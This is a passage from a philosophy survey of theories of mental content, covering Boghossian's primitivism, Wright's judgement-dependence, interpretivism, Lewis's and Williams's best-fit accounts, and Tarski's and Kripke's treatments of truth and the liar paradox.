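Boghossian insists that a theorist must choose between robust and deflationary truth, since otherwise she is punning on the word "true". Wright answers that the proposal is that "true" may mark different achievements in different areas, such as morals and the shapes of bodies, and that nobody is proposing to combine the two kinds of truth in a single concept. He finds no good objection to this proposal in Boghossian's paper.

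The non-factualist can be consistent, but only by giving her own view a weaker status. If merely correct opinions differ from true ones roughly as opinions about what is funny differ from opinions about shape, then non-factualism is itself an opinion of the less binding sort, and no argument for it could have the force of an argument about a matter of fact. Wright thinks this may seriously damage the position, and he leaves open the suspicion that it is incoherent when applied to everything. But he concludes that Boghossian has not found a simple contradiction in it.

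### Does the argument show that content exists?

The sentence "There are no sentences" correctly describes the world in the age of the dinosaurs. But it is false whenever anyone writes it down, and writing it proves that there is at least one sentence. The proof works because everybody agrees, whatever they think about language, that a person who writes it has written a sentence.

"There is no content" would refute itself if everybody agreed that nobody could mean anything by it without content. But someone who denies content doesn't agree. She thinks that some other account, which she admits she doesn't have, will describe what she is doing when she writes the sentence. Insisting that she must be expressing a content assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The argument also doesn't affect someone who stays silent about whether words refer, which Price distinguishes from denying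 that they do.

So the argument from self-application shows how much someone who denies content has to replace, including the ordinary descriptions of herself as holding a view, having reasons for it and wanting to convince people. At present nobody can do without these descriptions, but it doesn't follow that they are true, so the argument does not prove that content exists. Wright compares this to ethics. An irrealist about morals can accept that we can't see how to dispense with moral thought and still hold that there are no moral facts.

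Devitt gives the better reason to believe in content, which is that descriptions in terms of belief and meaning explain a great deal in everyday life and in the sciences. This reason is empirical, so new theories could overturn it, and Devitt and Rey think that is as it should be. If people have thoughts with truth conditions, that is a substantial fact about the world, and it would be surprising if anyone could establish it so easily.

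A proof that content exists would not show that content is irreducible. To show that, a primitivist needs separate arguments against each reductive theory, and Boghossian's argument from background beliefs works only against theories that require error-free circumstances. He also rejects the view that our best judgements fix content, arguing that those judgements must already have content. He argues for robust realism by eliminating its rivals, and Littlejohn observes that he says little about how robust realism avoids their difficulties. Someone who thinks that one of the rivals, such as Rupert's theory, is still viable has no reason yet to accept robust realism.

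### Is primitive meaning mysterious?

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, unlike any sensation or disposition. He thought it might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it left the nature of the state "completely mysterious". He could not see how each of us can be confident about what he means if the state, unlike a headache, has no distinctive feel. He also could not see how a finite state in a finite mind could settle the right answer to endlessly many sums.

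Boghossian replies to Kripke that a primitivist need not suppose that there is one primitive state for each word of English. A word in a public language gets its meaning through a complicated process involving many beliefs and intentions, perhaps along the lines Grice suggested, and a primitivist can still study that process. She instead takes as primitive the content of those beliefs and intentions, which Grice left unexplained.

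Our confidence about what we mean may not depend on a distinctive feeling, since a mental state may be open to introspection without having a feel of its own. Boghossian's example is the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A person knows at once which way she is seeing it, although he says the qualitative character of the experience is the same both times.

Boghossian replies to the complaint about endless sums that any state with a general content bears on endlessly many cases, and that the whole discussion began from this observation. Repeating it in a tone of disbelief gives no reason to think that there are no such states. Kripke would need to argue either that only natural properties are real or, independently, that contentful states are impossible, and Boghossian finds neither argument in the book.

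This is a fair defence against the charge that primitive content is impossible, but it doesn't make such content any less mysterious. The primitivist holds that thinking of addition settles the answer to a sum nobody has ever done, without explaining how.

### Three difficulties

At the end of his 1989 paper, Boghossian lists three problems for robust realism. The mildest is that the view may leave philosophers of content with nothing to do. He answers that they could still work out how words get their meaning from thoughts, and what principles people use when they interpret one another. They could also ask what makes a state a belief and not a wish, and whether grasping some contents depends on grasping others. These are real questions, but none of them leads to a complete account of what makes "horse" refer to horses, which is what a theory of content was meant to give.

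A harder problem is how people know their own thoughts. Boghossian says that no one has a satisfactory explanation, and that a reductionist is probably worse off. If Neil's thought is about horses because of what he is disposed to apply it to, he seems able to find out what he is thinking only by inferring it from his dispositions. But nobody can know everything about their own mind by inference, because they would have to know the contents of the thoughts they were inferring from. A reductionist might reply that Neil can know that he is thinking about horses without knowing what this consists in. If so, primitivists and reductionists have much the same problem, and it doesn't favor primitivism.

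Boghossian considers the problem of causation the most serious. Neil reaches for his glass because he believes that there is wine in it. Donald Davidson argued that a belief can explain an action in this way only if it helps to cause the action. The content of the belief surely matters too, since Neil would not have reached if he had believed that the glass held vinegar. But the movement of his arm is a physical event. If irreducible content is among its causes, a complete physics would omit one of the causes of a physical event, which Boghossian finds implausible. If physics omits no causes, content seems to have no causal role. A reductionist can say that content is one of the physical causes under another description. This is not straightforward for a theorist who thinks that content depends on the history of Neil's ancestors, since that history is not present in his arm. Littlejohn points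 out that reductionists might even be able to argue from causation that the natural facts must settle the facts about content, whether or not anyone can say how.

Boghossian allows that the problem may eventually undo primitivism. It is especially awkward if the best reason for believing in content is that beliefs explain what people do. A primitivist who concluded that content causes nothing would lose that reason. She would also have to accept that the content of her own belief in robust realism did not help cause her to defend it.

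## The constitutive view: content fixed by judgement or interpretation

Boghossian lists self-knowledge among the difficulties for primitivism, and Crispin Wright started from the same difficulty but reached a different view. Neil knows at once, without watching himself, that he intends to go shopping. According to Boghossian, Wright argued that neither introspection nor inference could explain this if the intention were a fact independent of Neil's judgement about it. An intention has no feel of its own for him to notice, and he hasn't worked it out from evidence. In *Meaning and Intention as Judgement Dependent*, Wright compares such judgements to judgements of colour, which on an old view owe more to our own responses than to anything in nature. On his account, when Neil judges in suitable conditions that he intends to go shopping, his judgement makes it the case that he does, rather than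 detecting his intention.

On these constitutive views, content depends on judgements that already have content. Wright appeals to the thinker's own judgements, while Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett appeal to those of an interpreter. In both cases, one can ask where those judgements get their content.

### The order-of-determination test

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces Wright's question to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love an action if and only if it is pious. Socrates thinks the gods love pious actions because they are pious, whereas Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. Wright asks the same question about people's best judgements. He starts from a claim about a thinker S, a proposition p, and conditions C that are good for judging whether p:

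Under conditions C, S would judge that p if and only if p.

Suppose p is the proposition that a certain rose is red. S may have good eyes and detect a colour that the rose has whether or not anyone judges it to be red. Or to be red may just be to be judged red by people like S in good light. The biconditional would be true either way, and Wright's order-of-determination test is a method for deciding which explanation is correct.

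For S's judgements to determine the facts, the biconditional must meet four requirements. First, the theorist must specify C in substantial terms. If C is "whatever S needs to be right", the biconditional is trivially true whatever p is. Second, anyone who has the relevant concept must be able to know the biconditional a priori, by reflection alone. If it took evidence to show that S's best judgements match the facts, they could conceivably have failed to match, so something else must determine the facts. Third, C must not presuppose any of the facts at issue, since those facts would then be settled before S judged. Fourth, there must be no better explanation of why the biconditional meets the other three requirements than that S's judgements determine the facts.

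Pain shows why the last requirement is necessary. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this biconditional is substantial, a priori and free of presuppositions about her pain. But her direct awareness of her pain is enough to explain why she is never wrong about it.

Wright also had to decide where to put C. Suppose we define a red thing as one that S would judge to be red if C held. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark, and it will turn green if anyone puts the light on. S would not judge it to be red in good light, so the definition wrongly implies that it isn't red now. Wright therefore puts the conditions first:

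C → (p ↔ S judges that p)

This version is true of the chameleon, but it implies nothing about things when C doesn't hold.

Because Wright isn't trying to reduce anything, he can mention mental states when he specifies C, whereas dispositional theorists can't when they specify the error-free circumstances O. He can include a thinker's concepts and attention, but not the facts her judgements are supposed to settle.

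### Colour, shape and intention

Wright thinks colour passes the test. S looks attentively at a nearby, stationary object in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. She has normal eyesight and the concept of red, and has no doubt that conditions are good. This description neither presupposes what colour the object is nor makes S right by definition. Yet anyone who understands "red" can see that, in these conditions, the red things are the ones people judge to be red.

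Shape fails the test. A square table-top can look like a trapezium from one side, so S has to look at it from several positions. The table must keep its shape while she moves, and adding this to C presupposes that it has a shape before she judges it. Wright suggests that several observers could avoid this problem by looking from different positions at the same moment. But people also measure things, and a table-top is roughly square if its sides would measure about the same and its angles about ninety degrees. Careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring, but we know this only from experience and could not learn it by reflecting on the concept of a square. The biconditional for shape is therefore not a priori, and S's judgements at best track shapes that things have anyway.

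In the case of intention, S judges what she herself intends. Conditions C require her to have the concept of intention, to attend to the question of what she intends, and to be free of self-deception. Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that might lead her to be ignorant or wrong about her intentions. Ruling it out comes close to ruling out error by definition, so C is no longer substantial.

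Wright's solution is to treat the absence of self-deception as a default. If Neil says he intends to give up wine, others are entitled to believe him until they have evidence against it, such as his ordering another case. Wright therefore drops the condition about self-deception from C. The shorter biconditional is sometimes false, so nobody can know a priori that it always holds, but in any particular instance it is reasonable to believe it without evidence. Wright thinks the best explanation of this is that Neil's judgement determines what he intends unless his behaviour overturns it. He suggests a similar account of meaning, on which a speaker means addition by "plus" because she judges that she does, unless her later use of the word is evidence against it.

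The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) raise the question of animals, such as a dog that may intend to dig up a bone without having the concept of intention. C then doesn't hold, so the biconditional implies nothing about the dog. They also raise the question of whether self-deception shows that there are facts about intentions that don't depend on a person's view of herself. Wright answers that when Neil's view of himself fits his behaviour and his other attitudes well enough, nothing further makes it true. But then judgement and behaviour fix his intentions together. Ordering wine also conflicts with Neil's judgement only because the judgement is about giving up wine, so the judgement needs a content before his behaviour can overturn it.

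### Boghossian's objection

Boghossian argues that judgement cannot constitute facts about mental content in general. The argument has three premises:

1. If S's best judgements constitute facts of some kind, nothing on the judgement side of the biconditional, including C, may presuppose facts of that kind.
2. The judgement side always describes S as judging that something is so, and any such judgement has a content.
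3. Facts about the contents of judgements are facts about mental content.

So the judgement side of a biconditional about mental content in general presupposes the kind of fact that S's judgements were supposed to constitute. Wright accepts the first premise and uses it to argue that shape is not judgement-dependent. The second premise is hard to deny, because a judgement without content could not settle one matter rather than another.

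Boghossian agrees that judgement can constitute facts about "the chic or the fashionable", and perhaps facts about colour. The judgement that a hat is chic or a rose is red has a content, but the fact it constitutes is about the hat or the rose. The account is circular only when the facts are about content, because the judgements that constitute them must already have contents. Kripke's sceptic could raise this problem for Wright's account of "plus". If a speaker means addition because she judges that she means addition, the sceptic will ask what makes this a judgement about addition and not quaddition.

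Wright can't answer Boghossian by saying that his account was never reductive. He allows the concept of red to appear on both sides of the biconditional for colour, since S can have the concept before anything has settled which objects are red. But Boghossian's objection, which isn't about repeating a word, is that some facts about content must hold before S can judge anything.

Mark Johnston, whose ideas Wright drew on, raised a similar problem for judgement-dependence in general. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* quotes him asking how anyone's belief that P could determine the extension of P (the cases in which P holds). Johnston argues that a belief could do so only if it already had an extension, because otherwise it would be "devoid of content" and wouldn't constrain anything.

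This objection would also apply to colour, but there Wright has a reasonable reply. To judge that a rose is red, S has to know how to use the concept red, for instance to apply it to things that look a certain way. Her judgement then has a content, and which objects the concept is true of can still depend on how they look to people like her. The reply doesn't work for content as a whole, because S's grasp of the concept is one of the facts the theorist wants to explain.

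Johnston also has an argument about explanation. John may believe that a rose is red because it is red. If "The rose is red" is a priori equivalent to "John would judge in good conditions that the rose is red", Johnston thinks we should be able to swap them. But "John believes that the rose is red because he would judge in good conditions that it is" doesn't explain his belief. Wright could question whether such swaps preserve explanations. Neil is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, not because he is a bachelor, although the two descriptions are equivalent. But Johnston's example is causal and this one isn't, so the reply is incomplete.

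### Three replies to the objection

Wright could say that a further judgement gives the first one its content. Neil's judgement that he intends to go shopping would then have its content because he judges that he is making that judgement, and so on. Each judgement in the series is more complicated than the one before, and nobody could think more than the first few. Even if somebody could, every judgement would depend on the next one for its content, so none would have any.

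A more promising reply applies the view only to some mental states. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, finds such a view in Davidson. To intend to do something is to judge, without qualification, that doing it is desirable. Someone may judge that eating a sweet would be desirable in one respect, because it is sweet, but not intend to eat it because it may also be poisonous. This avoids circularity because judgements constitute intentions, and something else gives the judgements their content.

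The restriction makes the view consistent but reduces what it explains. When Neil judges that he intends to go shopping, he is already thinking about shopping. His judgement may settle that he intends to go rather than merely hopes to, but it can't explain how he can think about shopping at all. A theorist who holds the restricted view must also leave unexplained the content of her own judgement that the view is true.

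The last reply gives up the claim that one side of the biconditional determines the other. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, observes that a biconditional gives no obvious reason to treat either side as more basic. We could then say that contents and judgements about content depend on each other. Boghossian's objection would no longer apply, because this reply doesn't claim that judgement comes first. But Wright can hardly accept it, since the order-of-determination test is meant to find out which side comes first.

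The mutual dependence is also too weak to fix any contents. Suppose we swapped the contents of Neil's thoughts about horses and his thoughts about cows, including the thoughts in which he judges what he is thinking. He would still judge that he was thinking about horses when, and only when, he was. The biconditional is true whichever contents he has, much as every number satisfies Price's equation x = 2x/2. Some circular definitions do fix a value, but this one would need a further constraint to do so.

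### Interpretivism

Dennett and Davidson start from the judgements of other people. According to Byrne, both accept something like the following claim as a priori, where the Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human being:

x believes that p if and only if, were there a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, she would attribute to x the belief that p.

Byrne calls this interpretivism. To avoid making it trivial, he assumes that the interpreter doesn't know x's beliefs at the start.

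One of Dennett's examples is a computer that plays chess. Predicting its moves from its physical make-up or its design would be far too complicated in practice. It is easier to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent that wants to win, and ask what such an opponent would do. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. By 1979 he held that to believe something is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and that the system's beliefs are those in "the best (most predictive) interpretation". His interpreter uses the methods that people ordinarily use on each other, but never loses concentration or misses a relevant movement.

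Davidson's interpreter is like an anthropologist who doesn't know the local language. She may notice that people hold the sentence "Es regnet" true when it is raining. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that her evidence can't include detailed information about what the speakers believe, so she has to work out their beliefs and the meanings of their sentences together. If a man says "Es regnet" on a dry day, either he is mistaken or she has misunderstood the sentence. To make progress, she assumes that people are mostly right by her own standards, which is the principle of charity. Davidson claimed that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what speakers mean and believe.

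Byrne objects that thinkers can have beliefs that such interpreters would miss. Suppose Neil glimpses a rabbit while out walking, gives no sign of having seen it, and forgets it before he gets home. He believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only how he behaved would have no reason to attribute that belief to him. She would need to know what he would have done in other circumstances, for example if he had met a rabbit hunter on the path. Ordinary observers and anthropologists don't have a vast stock of such knowledge, so an interpreter who had it would no longer be an idealised version of either.

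Byrne also notes that Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences people hold true. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, and Byrne sees no reason to assume that she knows about this attitude but not about what people believe. Even if she knew which sentences people hold true, she would still need a way of learning every possible speaker's language, and Byrne finds no good argument in Davidson that she must have one.

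### Who interprets the interpreter?

The interpreter's attributions are themselves judgements with content. If Neil believes that there is a rabbit ahead because an interpreter would attribute that belief to him, her judgement needs a second interpreter to give it content, and so on without end. Appealing to merely possible interpreters doesn't help, because a possible judgement also needs content. Byrne concludes that interpretivism can't be an account of what constitutes facts about content. He treats it instead as a claim about how much an interpreter could find out, and uses the rabbit example to argue that this claim is false.

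Robert Williams makes a similar complaint about Dennett. If one person's beliefs depend on another's perspective, and that perspective consists partly of beliefs, the result is "a morass of circularities". *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes this complaint and sets out Tadeusz Zawidzki's reply. When one system interprets another, the interpreting system's own behaviour shows the kind of pattern that interpreters recognise. Interpreters therefore fall under the theory like everyone else, and Zawidzki describes the intentional stance as "recursively applicable".

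The reply shows that the theory is general but not that the regress stops. If the pattern in Neil's behaviour is enough to give him beliefs whether or not anyone could recognise it, then the pattern fixes the content of those beliefs, and the interpreter only draws our attention to it. If the pattern matters only because interpreters would recognise it, we still have to explain what gives their recognition its content.

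Hossein Khani, in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*, thinks that Byrne misreads Davidson by confusing two roles for an interpreter. To acquire concepts, a creature must actually communicate with another. The two respond to the same things and to each other, and when their responses differ they can begin to distinguish what seems so from what is so. Once someone has concepts, nobody needs to interpret her each time she speaks. She means what she judges that she means, provided that others could make sense of her. Wright likewise requires that a person's claims about her own intentions make sense in light of her conduct.

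If this reading is right, Davidson avoids the regress about particular utterances by assuming that speakers already have concepts, so Boghossian's objection applies to him as it does to Wright. Davidson then has to rely on his story about two creatures to explain where concepts come from. A child with a teacher can acquire concepts this way, but the teacher already has some. Two creatures without concepts could respond to each other, but Davidson requires them to interpret each other, which they couldn't yet do.

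### Best fit without an interpreter

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, poses what looks like Davidson's problem. We know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and we want to know what he believes, desires and means. But Lewis says he is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find this out. He treats the mighty knower who works out Karl's mind from physics as an optional way of dramatising the problem. Byrne therefore says that Lewis is not an interpretivist.

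On Lewis's account, Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whichever ones together best satisfy a set of constraints. Karl should have the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given his evidence and training, and they should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Given what his sentences mean, he and his companions should generally be trying to speak truthfully, and a finite set of rules should generate those meanings. What he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or ours. The fit need only be approximate, so Karl can be wrong or unreasonable about some things.

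Best-fit theories have an advantage over theories that need circumstances free of error. When Neil sees a currawong and thinks "Lo, a magpie", a best-fit theorist doesn't have to describe a situation in which no other belief could mislead him. She looks for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes most sense of him, which may include both the thought that the bird is a magpie and the false belief that only magpies live nearby.

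Lewis's principle of charity tells us to credit Karl, the person being interpreted, with the beliefs we would have had in his place. This may seem to make content depend on the interpreter again. Lewis answers that Karl should believe what he ought to believe, and that we can only go by our own opinion of what that is. If so, our opinion is just how we apply the principle, and the principle itself requires facts about what people ought to believe.

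Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, accepts such facts as a basic ingredient of his account, which has three layers. The first is perception and the intentions that directly control movement, whose contents come from functions, as they do in Neander's theory. The second is belief and desire, where the correct assignment of contents is the one that makes the agent most rational, given those perceptions and intentions. The third is public language, which gets its content from thought by convention.

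Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the second layer with an example. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, who has no language, and she moves out of its way. On one interpretation, she believes that the rock is coming towards her and wants not to be hurt. On another, she believes that it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Both explain her movement, but she has visual evidence that the rock is approaching and reason to avoid pain. The first interpretation is correct because it makes her more rational.

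This doesn't require anyone to judge anything, so the regress of interpreters stops. The rules of rationality do refer to contents. One rule, for example, is that evidence of an approaching rock justifies the belief that it is approaching. But a rule can refer to a content without assuming that anyone has a thought with that content, just as the rules of chess referred to checkmate before anyone had played. The perceptual evidence already has content, but that content comes from functions, not beliefs. Williams's theory therefore avoids Boghossian's circle, though it inherits the indeterminacy problem that the frog example raises for functional theories.

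Williams's solution leaves the facts about justification unexplained, so it isn't the full reduction that Fodor wanted. Its success also depends on what makes one belief more reasonable than another. If a belief were more reasonable because people judge it to be, or would agree on it after discussion, their judgements would need content first and the circle would return. The regress stops only if the facts about rationality don't depend on what anyone thinks about them.

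The constraints may not pick out just one assignment. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines arguments that nothing settles whether "London" refers to London or Sydney. Suppose we let "London" refer to Sydney and "Sydney" to London, and reinterpret every other word to compensate. "Is on the Thames" would then apply to Sydney, so "London is on the Thames" would still be true. Lewis answered by favouring assignments on which words stand for more natural properties.

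Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, raises a different worry about Lewis's later version for language, in which the correct assignment is roughly the one that comes closest to making a speaker's total theory true. The interpretation of every word then depends on everything she accepts, and even her simplest statements implicitly refer to her whole theory. If she is a philosopher who accepts Lewis's account, the words she uses to state it get their content together with her words for horses and cows. This isn't circular, but a change of mind about horses could in principle alter what she means by "best fit".

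Pautz doubts that Williams's layered account can accommodate all beliefs. Without a language, Sally probably could not believe that a heap contains exactly 6,483,074 grains of sand, and presumably could not believe that content depends on the most rational assignment. On Williams's view, language gets its content from thought, so a sentence's meaning can't help to give her these beliefs. Williams replies that speech can still matter as behaviour, since an assignment of beliefs has to make sense of the noises people make, among other things. Pautz asks why, on this account, such noises should be essential to some beliefs and unnecessary for others. Without an answer, the theory explains Sally's belief about the rock better than it explains how anyone could believe the theory itself.

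## The recursive view: a base clause, fixed points and circular definition

Many other theories of content are layered, as Williams's is. According to Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, one widely accepted layered view is that public languages get their meaning from the minds of individual speakers, and the contents of those minds depend on facts about the individuals, such as properties of their brain states. Some philosophers think words get their meaning from speakers' beliefs and intentions, and others think they get it from the symbols of a private language in which each speaker thinks.

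Layering is a simple case of recursion. A recursive definition applies a rule to the rule's own results, starting from a base clause that doesn't depend on the rule. For example, a person's ancestors are her parents and the parents of her ancestors. The definition uses the word "ancestors", but this is harmless because the base clause, "her parents", doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how Davidson used recursion to explain why people with finite minds can understand infinitely many sentences. Someone who understands "Socrates sits", "Plato stands" and "and" can understand "Socrates sits and Plato stands", and she can keep joining sentences to it without limit.

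Defenders of the recursive view hope to apply a theory of content to itself in the same way. The theory's words would get their content from rules that start from a base, and some of those words would be about content that earlier steps had produced. Whether this works depends on what the base contains and how much content the rules can produce from it.

### When the layers form a circle

On the computational theory of mind, the mind works like a computer, and to have a belief is to stand in a certain relation to a symbol in one's head. Neil believes that Lincoln was president because he has a mental symbol with that meaning, and the symbol plays the right part in his thinking. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, asks in what sense the symbol means this. An ink mark can mean something in four ways. Its author may have intended that meaning, a reader may interpret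 it that way, a convention may license that interpretation, or there may merely be some possible scheme that pairs the mark with that meaning.

Intentions and interpretations are mental states, and conventions depend on mental states because they exist only if the people who use them share an understanding of them. So Neil's belief gets its content from a symbol, the symbol gets its content from somebody's intention, and the intention, being a mental state, gets its content from another symbol. The explanation never reaches anything without content.

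Horst also thinks such intentions are irrelevant. Suppose undetectable demons could read human brains and had assigned a meaning to every symbol in them. If the demons changed those meanings overnight, nobody's beliefs would change. Neil can't assign the meanings himself either. Thomas Reid and Edmund Husserl argued that to interpret a symbol as standing for Lincoln, a person must already be able to think about Lincoln without that symbol.

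Possible schemes avoid this problem, but there are too many of them. One scheme pairs Neil's symbol with Lincoln, another with the Crimean War and another with the number two, so his belief would be about all three. Requiring a scheme to make sense of the whole system helps only a little, because a machine that adds the natural numbers can equally be interpreted as adding the even numbers. Horst says that any formal system has an interpretation on which it is about numbers, yet Neil's thoughts about Lincoln are not about numbers.

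Fodor, who held a computational theory, agreed that printed words get their meaning from thoughts but denied that mental symbols do. His conditions of asymmetric dependence don't mention anyone's intentions. Horst answers that the circle doesn't depend on how a symbol acquires its meaning. An ink mark's meaning something consists in its having the right intentions, conventions or schemes behind it, and a mental symbol with the same property would need them too. But a reductive theorist can say that mental symbols have content in a different sense, which consists in a causal relation or a function. Horst allows that this theory might be interesting but thinks it is no longer the computational one. So his objection defeats theories whose lowest layer contains symbols in the ordinary sense, but not those whose lowest layer has no content.

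Speaks argues that beliefs depend partly on the meanings of sentences in a public language. If those meanings also depended on speakers' beliefs, his account would be circular, and he acknowledges that several such questions threaten his view. Recursion suggests an answer, since two things can depend on each other harmlessly if both start from something else. Speaks also counts the contents of perceptions among the foundations of content. A child might get some beliefs from perception, use them to learn her first words, and get more beliefs from the words. The theorist would still have to explain what gives perceptions their content.

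### Tarski's definition of truth

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth recursively for a whole formal language. A tiny fragment of German illustrates the method. The base clauses are that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is white. One rule makes a simple sentence true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name refers to. Other rules deal with longer sentences, so that "S and S*" is true if and only if S is true and S* is true. (Tarski needed a more general notion, satisfaction, for sentences containing "every" and "some".) The definition is adequate only if it implies a sentence of this form for every sentence of the language:

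"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Philosophers call this pattern schema T. Tarski required the right-hand side to translate the German sentence, so he took meaning for granted and used it to define truth. Davidson later used truth to explain meaning.

Field (1972) argued in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski reduced truth to other semantic notions. Tarski's definition explains how "Schnee ist weiss" gets its truth condition from its parts, but it only lists what the parts refer to. Field compared this to listing the valence of each chemical element, which would not explain what valence is. Something else, such as a reductive theory, would have to explain what makes "Schnee" refer to snow.

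Tarski also proved that a language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. The proof applies to classical languages, in which every predicate is either true or false of each thing, and which are rich enough to describe their own sentences. Kurt Gödel had shown that arithmetic is rich enough, because one can number the sentences and treat statements about them as statements about numbers. He had also found a method that yields, for any predicate in such a language, a sentence that in effect attributes the predicate to itself. Suppose that the language contains a predicate "true" that obeys schema T. Then it also contains "not true", and Gödel's method yields a sentence λ for which the following holds:

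λ if and only if λ is not true.

But schema T requires this:

λ is true if and only if λ.

Together they imply that λ is true if and only if it is not true. This is the liar paradox. A classical language can't contain the predicate, because each of its sentences must be either true or false.

Paradox arises from combining self-reference with negation and a truth predicate that obeys schema T. Self-reference alone can be harmless, as in Serény's example from *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*: "consists of four words" consists of four words.

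The usual response was to define truth for each language in a further one, as in the series of languages that Russell suggested for the *Tractatus*. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objects that ordinary speakers can't sort their statements into levels in advance. Suppose that John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false," and Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each means to include the other's remark. If every statement has a fixed level and can be only about statements at lower levels, at most one of them can succeed. But we can often work out who is right. If anything else Dean has said about Watergate is true, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

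### Kripke's stages

Kripke's solution is to have a single word "true", which applies to sentences containing that word, and to allow some sentences to have no truth value. He imagines teaching the word to someone who understands the rest of the language. She may call a sentence true exactly when she may assert it, and may deny that it is true exactly when she may deny it. At first this rule gives her verdicts only on sentences that don't contain "true", but she can use those verdicts to reach others.

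Consider these five sentences:

A. Snow is white.

B. A is true.

C. B is true.

D. D is true.

E. E is not true.

D is the truth-teller and E is the liar. At stage 0 the learner has no verdicts about what is true, and at each later stage she applies "true" according to the previous stage's verdicts.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Snow is white | true | true | true | true |
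| B. A is true | no value | true | true | true |
| C. B is true | no value | no value | true | true |
| D. D is true (truth-teller) | no value | no value | no value | no value |
| E. E is not true (liar) | no value | no value | no value | no value |

She can settle A by looking at snow. That gives her a verdict on B, which gives her one on C. To settle D, she would already need a verdict on D, and the same goes for E.

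Kripke borrowed the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for compound sentences in which some parts have no truth value. An "or" sentence is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and it is false only if both parts are false. "Not" swaps true and false, and leaves a sentence without a value as it is. Under these rules, a sentence that has received a value keeps it as other sentences receive theirs.

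The series that begins with A, B and C continues endlessly in the same way, and each sentence in it gets its value one stage after its predecessor. "Every sentence in the series is true" therefore can't get a value at any finite stage. Kripke adds a stage that collects all the values assigned at the finite stages, and then continues as before. Since the sentences of the language form a set, the process must eventually stop assigning new values. Applying the rule then returns the same assignment it was applied to, so that assignment is a fixed point.

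Because the learner began with no verdicts about truth, she reaches the least fixed point, and every other fixed point agrees with all its verdicts. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value at the least fixed point. In the circumstances above, Dean's and Nixon's remarks are grounded, although each is about the other. But whether a sentence is grounded can depend on facts that the speaker doesn't know. If all their other remarks about Watergate had been false, each of the two remarks would have been true if and only if the other was false, and nothing would have settled which one was true.

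There are other fixed points. Suppose the learner starts by counting D as true. D says only that it is true, so it comes out true again at the next stage, and she can go on to a fixed point in which D is true. If she starts by counting D as false, she reaches one in which it is false. Neither choice breaks her instruction. But if she counts E as true, it comes out false at the next stage, because it says that it isn't true, and if she counts it as false, it comes out true. No fixed point gives E a value, and Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical.

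A sentence can be ungrounded without leaving the learner a free choice of truth value. Kripke's example is a sentence F that reads "Either F or its negation is true". It has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in some other fixed points and false in none.

### What Kripke left to a further language

Kripke's language contains its own truth predicate but not his theory. He constructs the least fixed point in the language of set theory, and the words "grounded" and "paradoxical" also belong to that language. The learner can't even report that the liar sentence, E, isn't true. The process never makes E true, but if she says "E is not true", she is asserting E, which her instruction forbids. Kripke admits that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" is still present.

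One remedy is to let "true" be false of everything that isn't true at the fixed point. The learner can then correctly say that E is not true. But her assertion is true and has the same wording as E, so her word "true" no longer covers all the truths of her language, and she needs another word that does.

Kripke finds this acceptable because he is modelling how people speak before they reflect on the paradoxes. A theory of content is a product of such reflection, so its author has more reason to worry. If she holds that some sentences lack truth conditions, she will want to say so in the language the theory covers. But that language will then allow sentences such as "This sentence is either false or ungrounded", which leads to contradiction just as the liar does. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) considers languages built on Kripke's least fixed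 points and avoids this result by excluding self-reference through the ungroundedness predicate.

Suppose someone writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1, and then writes the same words on line 2. Line 1 seems defective, and line 2 seems to report the defect correctly. Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, therefore assigns truth values to particular inscriptions, not to the sentence they share. His procedure follows each inscription to the ones it is about. If it finds a closed loop that it can't resolve, it marks every member of the loop as a failure, and someone writing outside the loop can then truly say that the inscriptions inside are not true. A theorist can therefore say in her own language that the liar fails, as long as her statement isn't part of the loop. She must also accept that two inscriptions of the same words, with the same references, can have different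 truth values.

Kripke credits Hans Herzberger with introducing groundedness explicitly in a 1970 paper, *Paradoxes of Grounding in Semantics*, which drew on unpublished work with Jerrold Katz. Herzberger's notion concerns what sentences are about. *Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander 2005) defines a similar notion, on which a sentence is ungrounded if it begins an endless path where each item refers to the next.

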